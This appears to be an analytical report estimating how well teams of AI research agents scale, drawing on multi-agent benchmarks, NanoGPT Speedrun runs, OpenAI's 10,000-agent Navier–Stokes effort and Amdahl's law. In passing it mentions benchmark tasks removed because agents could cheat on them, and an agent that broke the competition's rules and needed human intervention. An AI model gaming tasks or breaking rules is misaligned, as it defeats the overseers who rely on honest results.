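Testing a wider range of team sizes makes the estimate of lambda more precise. If the true lambda is 0.5 and the experimenters may misjudge the speed-up by 30 percent in either direction, comparing 1 agent with 10 gives an estimate between about 0.35 and 0.61, while comparing 1 with 100 gives an estimate between about 0.42 and 0.56.

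### What Avalon-M1 implies

In *Avalon-M1*, the closest published approach to this test, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized language model to work in organisations. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists, and they all share files and a message board. In training, every member received the same reward for the joint result. A time limit made parallel work worthwhile, because an organisation that split a job well could finish more of it.

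Zarov and colleagues then compared organisations with a budget of eight hires against a single agent that could not submit an answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. Over 12 benchmarks, the two got similar average scores, but the single agent took about three times as long. The paper does not calculate an exponent, but a threefold speed-up from nine agents implies one:

λ = log(3) / log(9) = 0.5

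If the same exponent held at larger sizes, 100 agents would work ten times as fast as one. The estimate for olympiad-level mathematical proofs is slightly lower, with a lambda of 0.46. The organisation scored 39.0 percent in 48 minutes per problem, and the single agent scored 38.8 percent in 132 minutes. On difficult software repairs, the organisation was four times as fast but solved fewer (23.5 percent against 29.4 percent), so the speed-up is not measured at equal performance.

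This estimate of 0.5 is fragile, mainly because it depends on what counts as an agent. The single agent and the organisation wrote the same number of tokens, so an organisation that finished in a third of the time had, on average, about three members writing at once while the rest waited. Those three did three times as much useful thinking per hour as one agent, so lambda is 1 if only busy agents count. An AI company can give a waiting agent's chips to another project, so a lambda of 0.5 may be too low when R is the number of copies running.

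The comparison also favours the organisation, because the single agent was told to keep working and improve its answer when it tried to submit early. Some of that extra time was probably wasted, and a single agent that stopped when it was ready would have finished much sooner. On 11 of the 12 benchmarks, the organisation wrote four to eight times as many tokens as such an agent and took 0.7 to 2.6 times as long. Where the extra tokens didn't raise the score, hiring specialists gave no speed-up.

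Other weaknesses could move the figure in either direction:

- Zarov and colleagues calculated the times instead of measuring them. They assumed that every agent reads 15,000 tokens a second and writes 50, added the measured running time of its tools, and followed the longest chain of dependent work. This removes delays caused by busy servers, but real speeds may differ.
- Eight hires was the maximum. If the typical organisation had only five members, a threefold speed-up would imply a lambda of 0.68.
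- Most of the model's training was in organisations. Zarov and colleagues did not have enough computing power to train an equivalent model to work alone, so the single agent may be weaker than it could have been.
- The tasks took minutes or a few hours and mostly had known answers.

Eight agents also scored within a point of the organisation on average when they worked without communicating and the same model then picked the best answer. They took about 1.8 times as long as the organisation because they had to wait for the slowest agent and then for the selection. Dividing the work therefore helped these organisations finish sooner but did little to improve their output.

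### Scores as the organisation grows

Zarov and colleagues also gave organisations budgets of two and four hires. The table shows the percentage score on six of their benchmarks.

| Kind of task | 1 agent | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| Research using a search tool (DRACO) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
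| Difficult software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 |
| Open-ended research and engineering (EdgeBench) | 18.5 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 18.1 |

Results on professional work and search, where members can work on separate parts, kept improving as organisations grew. On proofs, software repairs and EdgeBench, organisations of three or five agents did best, and those of nine did worse. Larger organisations also used more tokens, so their gains came partly from more thinking. On the 11 benchmarks where the largest organisation beat a single agent, a single agent forced to write as many tokens achieved about four fifths of the gain.

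EdgeBench is the closest to the direct test. Its problems run for up to 12 hours and score each team on its best result so far. Zarov and colleagues removed tasks that agents could cheat on and ran the remaining 49 four times at each team size. The single agent led at first, reaching half of its ceiling after 0.30 hours, while organisations took 0.34 to 0.38 hours because they had to hire and plan first. Organisations of up to three and five members overtook it after about 0.4 hours but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead. The largest organisation finished slightly behind the single agent.

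These small differences don't prove that lambda is near zero, because scores on EdgeBench rise very slowly late in a run. For example, if the five-member organisation had reached the single agent's final score after six hours, it would have been twice as fast and had a lambda of 0.43. The results for the nine-member organisation don't allow such a favourable reading, since it never finished ahead.

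A separate experiment with the DRACO search tasks limited research time. Organisations did worse than a single agent when they had 3 minutes, and better when they had 5, 10 or 20. The time spent getting organised is therefore small compared with the length of a project that takes days. However, the limit did not cover the final report, which the chief executive wrote afterwards and which is the hardest step to divide.

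### How much time coordination takes

Brooks's argument about pairs of people who need to talk applies directly to AI agents. Zarov and colleagues assume that each channel between two agents takes a share c of each agent's time. If all n agents talk to each other, each has n − 1 channels and spends c(n − 1) of its time coordinating. If communication follows a reporting tree, there are only n − 1 channels. Each channel takes time from two agents, so the average agent spends 2c(n − 1)/n of its time coordinating.

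The gap between the two patterns grows quickly with team size. With c at 15 percent, two agents spend 15 percent of their time coordinating under either pattern. Nine agents in a tree spend 27 percent on average, and the average stays below 30 percent however large the tree is. Nine agents who all talk to each other would need 120 percent of their time, which is impossible.

In Avalon-M1's organisations, coordination on long software and trading tasks rose from 12 percent of working time with one specialist to 30 percent with eight. The specialists mostly communicated through a central member, usually a lead engineer who wrote much of the code, and this tree-like pattern developed during training. Organisations that coordinated very little or very heavily scored below average, and large teams scored best when coordination took 15 to 20 percent of working time.

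If coordination were the only loss, nine agents that each spent 70 percent of their time on the task would do the work of 6.3, which gives a lambda of 0.84. If the true value is nearer 0.5, waiting and duplication would have to account for the rest of the penalty. With a tree structure, lambda should approach 1 in very large teams, because the share of time spent coordinating stops rising. Nine agents are far too few to confirm this, and an agent at the centre of a large tree could still become a bottleneck.

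In the same organisations, lines of code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41. The exponent was 0.31 in tasks with a fixed specification, such as rebuilding a known software library, and 0.66 in open-ended tasks, where extra agents had many worthwhile things to build.

These exponents leave out the chief executive. Zarov and colleagues calculate that if output were proportional to the size of the whole organisation, their method would give an exponent of about 0.73 rather than 1. Dividing by 0.73 corrects for this if the chief executive writes as much code as a specialist, and raises the open-ended exponent to 0.90 and the fixed-specification exponent to 0.42. However, Demirer and colleagues found that when developers adopted AI tools, lines of code rose far more than releases, so lines of code are a generous measure of progress.

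### Teams that share a fixed budget

Organisations of agents that had not been trained to work together did much worse than organisations of Avalon-M1 agents. Zarov and colleagues put two other models in the same system, and both scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks with eight hires than alone. On average, one model lost 2.7 points and the other lost 5.2, while Avalon-M1 gained 3.6. The other models may have been unfamiliar with the tools, but the difference means that an exponent measured with an ordinary model may overstate the penalty for agents trained to work together.

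Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget as a single agent, so their members had to share the budget. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that communicated directly with each other scored 9.2 percent higher. On a planning game, every kind of team scored at least 39 percent lower because each step depended on the ones before it, and a team whose members worked independently scored 70 percent lower.

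These are changes in score, not speed, so they don't translate into a lambda. A team that matched a single agent's score on the same budget would usually have finished sooner, and its lambda could be close to 1. But a loss of 39 percent or more shows that dividing some tasks among agents wastes much of the computing power.

Part of the loss comes from errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, because nobody checked results before the team used them, and that central coordination reduced this to 4.4-fold. A research organisation therefore has to put effort into review or accept unreliable results, and both reduce the gain from extra agents.

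They also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of a task's problems. The maximum score explains some of this, since an agent that already solves 60 percent can improve its score by at most 67 percent. But it can't explain why teams did worse than single agents. Coordination uses part of the fixed budget, and a capable agent needs less help.

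### Web applications, flags and hundred-agent teams

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, tested two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model built 50 web applications from written specifications, with a single agent either doing all the work or leading up to five others. Both models worked at medium and maximum effort, which sets how much a model thinks before acting.

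| Model and effort | Score alone | Score with team | Minutes alone | Minutes with team | Cost of team relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | 12.4 | 11.9 | 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | 38.4 | 27.6 | 1.8 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | 20.3 | 26.6 | 2.2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | 74.7 | 174.1 | 5.1 times |

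The 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was the only statistically significant difference in score. At maximum effort, Sol's team of six matched the single agent's score 1.4 times as fast, which implies a lambda of 0.18. At medium effort, the team scored higher but was not faster, so comparing times at an equal score requires guessing how long a single agent would need to reach the team's 84.9 percent. Drawing a straight line between the single agent's results at the two effort levels gives 29 minutes, which is 2.4 times as long as the team took and implies a lambda of 0.5. The estimate of lambda for the same model on the same task is therefore about 0.2 at maximum effort and 0.5 at medium effort.

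Teams led by Opus took longer than single agents at both effort levels, so their exponents are negative. The Sol lead divided the application among its subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. The Opus lead usually wrote down how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves, each of which waited for the last. Some of the penalty in this experiment therefore came from how the lead chose to organise the work, which better training or instructions might change.

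Vals AI ran each setup only once, and its scores were above 90 percent, which left little room for improvement. It found that most of the extra cost came from subagents rereading their own context. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Zarov and colleagues matched only the number of tokens that agents wrote, so their organisations may have used more computing power than their single-agent baseline.

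*Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, by Chris Shaw, describes an NTT Research experiment called the Flag Game, in which each agent sees a small part of a hidden flag and the group has to name the country. Accuracy rose from 4 agents to 16, levelled off at 32, and then fell as the group grew to 128. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the correct country while 64 split between two answers. Larger groups saw more of the flag, but they also found more evidence for wrong answers and reinforced each other's mistakes.

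This evidence is more about reaching agreement than about research. A laboratory doesn't need all of its agents to agree on one answer, and it can often test which answer is right. Even in the Flag Game, results improved when a stronger model read the other agents' reports and made the decision. A research organisation could still have the same problem when it must choose a single design for its next large model and no cheap experiment would settle the choice.

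The largest controlled comparison used Claude Opus 5.5. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic tested teams of one to a hundred agents on tasks lasting 24 hours, and scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns. This is close to a direct test, and it suggests that a team of a hundred can still do better than a smaller one, whereas Avalon-M1's organisations of nine did not beat smaller ones on several tasks. But diminishing returns are compatible with any lambda between 0 and 1. Estimating lambda would require knowing when each team reached the same score. For example, if a hundred agents took 2.4 hours to reach the score one agent reached in 24, lambda would be 0.5.

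In the same system card, Anthropic reports that a team of a hundred agents, given only messaging tools, organised itself into two levels while writing formal mathematical proofs, with about a dozen agents becoming intermediate leaders. On a task that involved a knowledge base, agents running the same model stayed in a flat group. The tree-like coordination that Avalon-M1 learned in training can therefore also appear without such training, in a team ten times as large, though only on some tasks.

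OpenAI used a larger team, with about 10,000 agents working at once, to produce its claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. People chose which version of the problem each group of agents received, moved agents between problems, and passed ideas between groups. This shows that 10,000 agents can contribute to one project, but nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so there is no speed-up from which to calculate lambda.

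A smaller project shows how suddenly a team can lose its advantage. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 agents build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. They worked well in parallel until they all ran into the same large bug. While they were stuck on it, the 16 agents got little more done than one would have, regardless of the project's average exponent.

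### Which of these tasks resemble AI research

AI research includes searching the literature, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. The experiments above suggest a different penalty for each, so the table gives the implied lambda by task. These exponents are converted from the published figures, and the original studies do not report them.

| Task | Source | Largest team | Implied lambda |
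|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Zarov and colleagues | 9 | 0.46 |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | Zarov and colleagues | 9 | 0.5 |
| Lines of code, open-ended software | Zarov and colleagues | 9 | 0.66 to 0.90 |
| Lines of code, fixed specification | Zarov and colleagues | 9 | 0.31 to 0.42 |
| Web applications, GPT-6 Sol | Vals AI | 6 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Web applications, Claude Opus 5.5 | Vals AI | 6 | Below 0 |

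Large teams did worst in the Flag Game and the planning game, which are also the tasks least like AI research. In both, the agents pursue one answer and can't usefully try several things at once. Building a web application to a specification is closer to AI research, because researchers spend much of their time writing code that has to fit with other code. But the product is known in advance, so a team gains nothing by exploring alternatives.

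EdgeBench, the NanoGPT Speedrun and Anthropic's 24-hour tasks are the closest matches to AI research. On EdgeBench, teams of three to five agents gained a little and a team of nine gained nothing. These gains are smaller than the exponent of 0.5 from shorter benchmarks implies, which is evidence that 0.5 is too high. The exponent for open-ended code is higher, but it measures how much code agents write, not how good it is.

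Each of these experiments tested one team on one problem. A company that spread 100,000 agents over thousands of problems would probably face a milder penalty than a hundred agents rewriting the same training program. But agents in these tests seldom had to wait long for an experiment, so they avoided much of the idle time that long training runs would cause.

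## Judging whether copies of one model repeat each other's work

Most estimates of lambda are based on human researchers, so to estimate it for AI researchers, one has to decide whether copies of one model hinder each other more than human colleagues do. Copies avoid several losses that human laboratories can't, but they may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from agents trying to improve small programs, and much of it measures something other than the parallelization penalty.

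### How copies differ from colleagues

Copies start with the same knowledge, so nobody has to train them. If a human laboratory doubles its staff at the start of a year and each newcomer takes three months to become useful, it loses an eighth of its working time that year. Its output rises only 1.75-fold, which looks like a lambda of 0.81 even if nobody repeats anyone's work.

Copies can also share what they learn more completely than people do. Zarov and colleagues describe how every agent in Avalon-M1's organisations can read any teammate's full working record, including the failed attempts that human scientists seldom publish. Human researchers can also leave for a rival company and take their memory of recent experiments with them, which copies don't do.

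These advantages justify a higher lambda only if the human estimate includes the loss that copies avoid. The time spent training newcomers lowers lambda for a project that has just grown, as in Brooks's example, but it barely affects a comparison between companies that have been the same size for years.

The main reason to expect a heavier penalty is that copies share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Two copies given the same problem are more likely to start with the same idea than two human researchers, who bring different training and hunches to it, although some randomness in how models write makes the copies diverge. In Avalon-M1's organisations, the members differed only in their instructions and in what they had read.

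Review by additional copies of a model is less useful when the copies miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of errors, two reviewers who miss errors independently let through 1 percent. But if half of the missed errors are ones that every copy overlooks, two copies let through 5.3 percent, and a thousand copies still let through 5 percent. A laboratory needs experiments, a different model or a person to catch the rest.

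### The apple-picking model

A model may also run out of improvements that it is able to find, however many copies are looking. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can only reach the lower branches. The apples are possible improvements to a program. People can find all of them in time, while agents can find only a share h. The share of apples left on the tree is:

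remaining = h × e^(−a−p) + (1 − h) × e^(−p)

Here a is the agents' effort multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, and p is the same product for the people. Cunningham and Shetty's λ is the robot's reach and is unrelated to the parallelization exponent.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, 20 of which are within agents' reach. One agent run finds 80 percent of those within its reach, and a week of human work finds 10 percent of all the improvements that remain.

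| Agent runs | Improvements found | Weeks of human work that would find as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 19.8 | 2.1 |
| Any number | 20 at most | 2.1 |

The second run adds only a fifth as much as the first, because the first has already found most of the improvements the agent can find. People find 10 improvements in one week and 19 in two, so a second week of human work adds nearly as much as the first. If people had already found half of the improvements, an agent run would find 8 of the remaining 50, which is still worth 1.7 weeks of human work. After one agent run, however, the next is worth less than half a week.

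Cheaper agents don't help much either. If a run costs a tenth of a week's pay, a laboratory should buy about 2.3 runs and spend the rest of its money on people. If runs become 100 times cheaper, it should still buy only about five.

Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's contribution as of March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. They cite an experiment in which researcher Andrej Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 of the changes helped, and together these made training 11 percent faster. They also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said AI had helped solve about fifty problems on a well-known list of open problems, with some six hundred remaining.

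Each new generation of AI models can find improvements that earlier ones could not, so the theoretical model predicts a burst of progress after each release. It leaves out several things that could make agents more useful, such as working with people, or human discoveries that open up new improvements for agents to find.

The apple-picking model has no parallelization penalty, although the table might suggest a lambda close to zero. Only the agents' total effort appears in the formula, so two copies working for one day get as far as one copy working for two days. A hundred copies find the first 16 improvements 100 times as fast as one copy, which is a lambda of 1, and then soon run out of improvements to find.

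This result assumes that each agent searches at random, which may not be true of copies. With random search, a second copy often finds what the first one missed. If two copies instead try the same ideas in the same order without telling each other, they find the same 16 improvements and take as long as one copy would. A single copy working for two days would remember what it had already tried. The loss from parallel work is therefore how much less two copies accomplish in one day than one copy accomplishes in two.

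### What METR's expenditure horizon measures

In July 2026, METR used the same idea to value agents' work in money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human researcher make equal progress on a problem. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets and the human for larger ones.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT Speedrun. Two prolific human contributors estimated that they spent about 140 hours on six changes that together improved the program by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. A language model's estimates for other records came to about 16 hours for each 1 percent, after METR corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500, which METR used as the human cost of a 1 percent improvement.

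METR then ran six agents, each based on a different AI model, starting from the record of March 2026. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including the chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that METR could reproduce by rerunning their programs, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best were GPT-5.5, which improved the program by about 1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8, which improved it by about 1.5 percent.

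The competition's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60 percent of Opus 4.8's came from changes worth keeping. The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon is $3,300 if people must spend $2,500 to get a 1 percent improvement, but it falls to $120 if they must spend $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if they must spend $10,000.

Each run in the study had one agent, whose later dollars bought less than its earlier ones. This shows falling returns to cumulative spending, but the parallelization penalty concerns agents that spend money at the same time, and METR never varied the number of agents. An agent that gets stuck after $3,000 is compatible with any lambda. Ten copies might get stuck at the same point in a tenth of the time (a lambda of 1), or they might all make the same discoveries and take as long as one copy (a lambda of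 0).

The flattening curves don't give a good estimate of beta either. METR found that the human effort needed for each 1 percent improvement stayed about the same as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a beta near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, but the program was apparently not getting much harder for people to improve at a stage where these agents had almost run out of ideas. A forecaster who used the agents' results to estimate how fast research gets harder would mistake the limits of particular models for a property of the problem.

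### Newer runs

Agents improved quickly after METR's study. In August 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for training them, published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The paper describes 153 runs with 18 models on another track of the competition, where the aim is to reach the target quality in as few training steps as possible. The agents started at 3,290 steps and had no internet access. The human record was 2,600 steps.

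Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. GPT-5.5, one of the two best models in METR's study, closed 8 percent. The two models did not have equal time, but Fable 5 was also far ahead after 24 hours. The apple-picking model predicts this result when a new generation reaches higher branches, although newer models may also have learned about recent methods during training.

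Fable 5 still had diminishing returns. Its best run saved 280 steps in the first day and 284 over roughly the next seven and a half days. As in METR's study, these are returns to cumulative effort, so they don't measure lambda.

### How similar the ideas of copies are

According to Prime Intellect, almost every model found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The best models stood out for how carefully they ran and interpreted experiments. If models from different companies have the same ideas, copies of one model probably do so even more often. But Prime Intellect observed this overlap in the records of the runs and did not measure similarity. Different people would also reach the same ideas on a problem with only a few good solutions.

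Two runs of the same model finished about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which gives a measure of how much copies' results differ. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 10 copies would be about 74 steps ahead of the average copy, and the best of 100 about 120 steps ahead. Fable 5's best run gained 284 steps by continuing for about another week. Running 100 copies for a day and keeping only the best result would use more than 11 times as much agent time as that whole run, but would add less than half as many steps as the extra week did. Large numbers of copies are therefore worth running only if they combine their discoveries.

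The more two copies' discoveries overlap, the less they gain by combining them. If each copy makes the same number of equally useful discoveries, and a share o of one copy's discoveries also appears in the other's, together they make 2 − o times as many as one copy. The table converts the overlap into a lambda for going from one copy to two.

| Share of one copy's discoveries that the other also makes | Discoveries of two copies relative to one | λ for the doubling |
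|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 times | 1 |
| 25% | 1.75 times | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 0.58 |
| 75% | 1.25 times | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 time | 0 |

A laboratory could measure this overlap with few resources by starting two copies from the same program and comparing the changes they keep. The test works only when there are many improvements left to find. In the apple-picking example, two copies that search independently overlap by 80 percent because each finds most of what is within reach. As in the direct test, the experimenters should therefore also let one copy work for twice as long.

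The research that comes closest to measuring similarity between agents finds that it limits teams. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which teams of identical agents stopped improving because their outputs became correlated, and another in which agents' proposals became more alike as soon as they read each other's full solutions. If so, the ability to share everything at once, which should reduce the penalty for AI, can also increase it.

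### Getting copies to try different things

One remedy is to give each copy a different role. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. Some teams worked independently, some shared findings, and some shared findings and had specialised roles. Each role came with its own research direction, background knowledge and procedures. Zhou and colleagues could compare all three arrangements in seven cases, covering four kernels and two models.

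Sharing alone helped in five cases and hurt in two. In the worst case, the finished kernel took 31 percent longer to run than the independent team's. Averaged over the seven cases, sharing alone made kernels only about 2 percent faster. Sharing with roles gave the best kernel every time and cut running time by 18 percent on average compared with independent work.

This suggests that copies repeat each other less when somebody tells them to look in different places. However, Zhou and colleagues ran each arrangement once per case and didn't measure how varied the agents' ideas were. The roles also came with extra knowledge, which could have helped even if every agent pursued the same idea.

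Another remedy is to discard the agents' memory. Tan and colleagues compared three ways of spending the same budget, $20 or $40 per run: one agent working continuously, four working separately, and a team of four that could see each other's programs. Three times during each run, the team deleted everything except its best program and started again with fresh agents. The table shows averages over three runs.

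| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest score, in thousands (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Puzzle-solving score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Running time of a program on a simulated chip, in cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Prediction error of a small language model (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

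Four separate agents did at least as well as one on every task for the same money. If they worked side by side at the same pace, they also finished in about a quarter of the time, which would imply a lambda of 1 or more. But the lone agent is a weak baseline, because long sessions made agents more likely to give up. On the chip task, about 70 percent of the lone agents' turns produced no new program, and in almost all of these the agent declared that it could go no further. One agent wrote that 1,710 cycles was the practical limit but later reached 1,644, and the best forgetting team reached 1,077.

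A fairer comparison gives every agent a fresh start. On the programming contest, Tan and colleagues took runs that had stalled, cleared the agents' memories and let each agent make 30 more attempts. One agent improved its score by 4.5 percent, four separate agents by 7.0 percent, and four that could see each other's programs by 9.2 percent. If progress is measured by these gains, lambda is about 0.3 for the separate agents and 0.5 for the team.

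Both figures are rough. The gains varied so much between repeated runs that the three could be equal, and the groups of four started from better programs, which were probably harder to improve. Comparing gains instead of times also underestimates lambda. The experiment is still one of the few that hold the length of work fixed and change only the number of agents.

Forcing agents to be original has worked less well. In Prime Intellect's earlier *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, beating a human result of 2,990, but it built on methods people had published, some of them while the agents were running. In a separate stage that allowed only novel ideas, neither agent could improve on the starting program. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because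 an agent had broken the rules or fixated on one method.

In the same experiment, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex first worked separately. Claude Code got down to 3,100 steps and Codex to 3,296. Each later continued with access to both agents' earlier work, and they finished at 3,040 and 3,037. Sharing helped Codex, the weaker agent, catch up, but after that the two were searching from nearly the same starting point.

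Roles, restarts and rules about sharing are examples of what Phil Trammell calls parallelization technology, and a laboratory can do research to improve them. An exponent measured with today's teams may therefore be too low for better-organised teams.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The group of about 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes proof is the largest example of copies working on one problem. OpenAI let agents communicate only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Working in both directions kept the groups from all pursuing the same guess, but it meant that some were trying to prove something false.

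International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. That is about 41 tokens a second for each of 10,000 agents, close to the 50 that Zarov and colleagues assumed for an agent that writes continuously. If OpenAI's model works at a similar speed, its agents spent little time waiting. Each sent about three messages an hour, so coordination probably also took little of their time. These figures don't measure how often the agents pursued the same idea.

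OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as solved, but according to International Business Times, nobody had independently verified the proof that week, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. Another AI model had spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. This check makes errors in the reasoning unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean version states the right problem.

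Without a smaller team for comparison, even a verified proof would not show how speed scales with the number of agents. The 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time. If a single agent would also have needed 100 years, the group was 10,000 times as fast and lambda was 1. If 99 percent of the group's work was repetition and dead ends that a single agent would have avoided, the single agent would have needed one year, so the group was about 100 times as fast and lambda was 0.5.

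OpenAI also tried other famous problems with the same model, and the Navier–Stokes work used less than half of the total tokens. A success picked from several attempts makes large groups look more productive than they are on average. Company executives put the cost of this one proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), so running the direct test at this scale would be expensive.

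## Allowing for research steps that cannot be divided

No single value of lambda can hold for every number of researchers, because any fixed value implies that a big enough workforce could finish any project almost at once. Finishing a project in ten minutes that would take one researcher a year means working 52,560 times as fast. That takes 5.5 million researchers at a lambda of 0.7, and about 630 billion at the heavier penalty of 0.4.

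Forethought expects AI companies to have enough computing power for many millions of copies within a few years, so a forecaster could easily run into this problem. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to make a robot factory build each robot faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

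Trammell would keep the standard equation. In a 2025 interview with Epoch AI, where he is now head of economics, he called it simple and insightful for anyone who doesn't extrapolate too far beyond the data. Applying it to a hundredfold increase in researchers within months would mean extrapolating far beyond the data.

### Amdahl's law

The oldest way to allow for indivisible steps comes from computing. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If a share f of the work doesn't speed up at all and the rest becomes G times as fast, then:

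total gain = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / G)

The denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one. That share can't fall below f, however large G becomes, so the total gain can't exceed 1/f. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science. If AI makes 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast, the work as a whole gets done only about 65 percent faster.

Amdahl's law can be combined with the exponent λ. With N times as many researchers, the gain on the part of the work they can share is G = N^λ. The table shows the total gain at λ = 0.7.

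| Share of work that doesn't speed up (f) | 10 times more researchers | 100 times more | 1,000 times more | 1 million times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 25 | 126 | 16,000 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 20 | 56 | 99 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 11 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

A small f is hard to detect in small experiments. Someone who compared one agent with ten in the 5 percent row would find a gain of 4.2 and calculate a lambda of 0.62. Extrapolating to 1,000 agents would give a gain of 72, but the true gain is 17. Lambda also matters less when some of the work can't be sped up. With 1,000 times as many researchers, the gains for lambdas of 0.4 and 0.7 differ by a factor of eight if all the work speeds up, but by a factor of less than two if 5 percent of it doesn't.

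Adding f to a model can count the indivisible steps twice. Human laboratories and software teams also wait for slow steps, so values of lambda estimated from their records already include some of that waiting. When a model includes f, lambda should cover only duplication and coordination, so it should be higher than these estimates.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) takes a similar approach to teams of AI agents, multiplying the number of agents by an "orchestration efficiency", the share of their effort not lost to managing them. With 100 agents and an f of 5 percent, reducing this efficiency from 100 to 50 percent lowers the gain only from 17 to 14, and the limit stays at 20. A laboratory close to the limit therefore gains little from better coordination and much more from shortening the slow step.

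The slow step depends on who is doing the research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models people working with AI agents and treats human judgment on unfamiliar decisions as the part that doesn't speed up. This limit would go away if AI systems made those decisions too, but the model doesn't cover such autonomous systems. Liang also says the most likely way for the paper's conclusions to fail is an agent that learns during a task.

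More generally, f falls as AI takes over more kinds of work, and halving f doubles the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds on this idea by deriving the conditions for an explosion from the speed of automation, whereas most earlier growth models start from fully automated research.

Amdahl's law also assumes that nothing can replace the slow step. Economists usually treat how replaceable a step is as a matter of degree. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones models the strength of bottlenecks separately from the share of tasks that AI performs and how well it performs them. A shortage of chips can impose its own ceiling (about 30 times today's pace, in one formula examined in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*), but buying more chips would raise that ceiling.

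### The longest chain of dependent steps

The share f is hard to observe directly. It is easier to list the steps of a project and mark which ones need an earlier result. No number of researchers can finish the project in less time than its longest chain of dependent steps takes, because each step in the chain has to wait for the one before it.

Suppose a project contains 1,000 days of work, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 20 days. Fifty researchers who share the work perfectly would need between 20 and 40 days, depending on how well the other steps fit around the chain. A thousand researchers would need at most 21 days, and a million would need 20. Adding researchers can therefore make the project at most 50 times faster than it would be with one.

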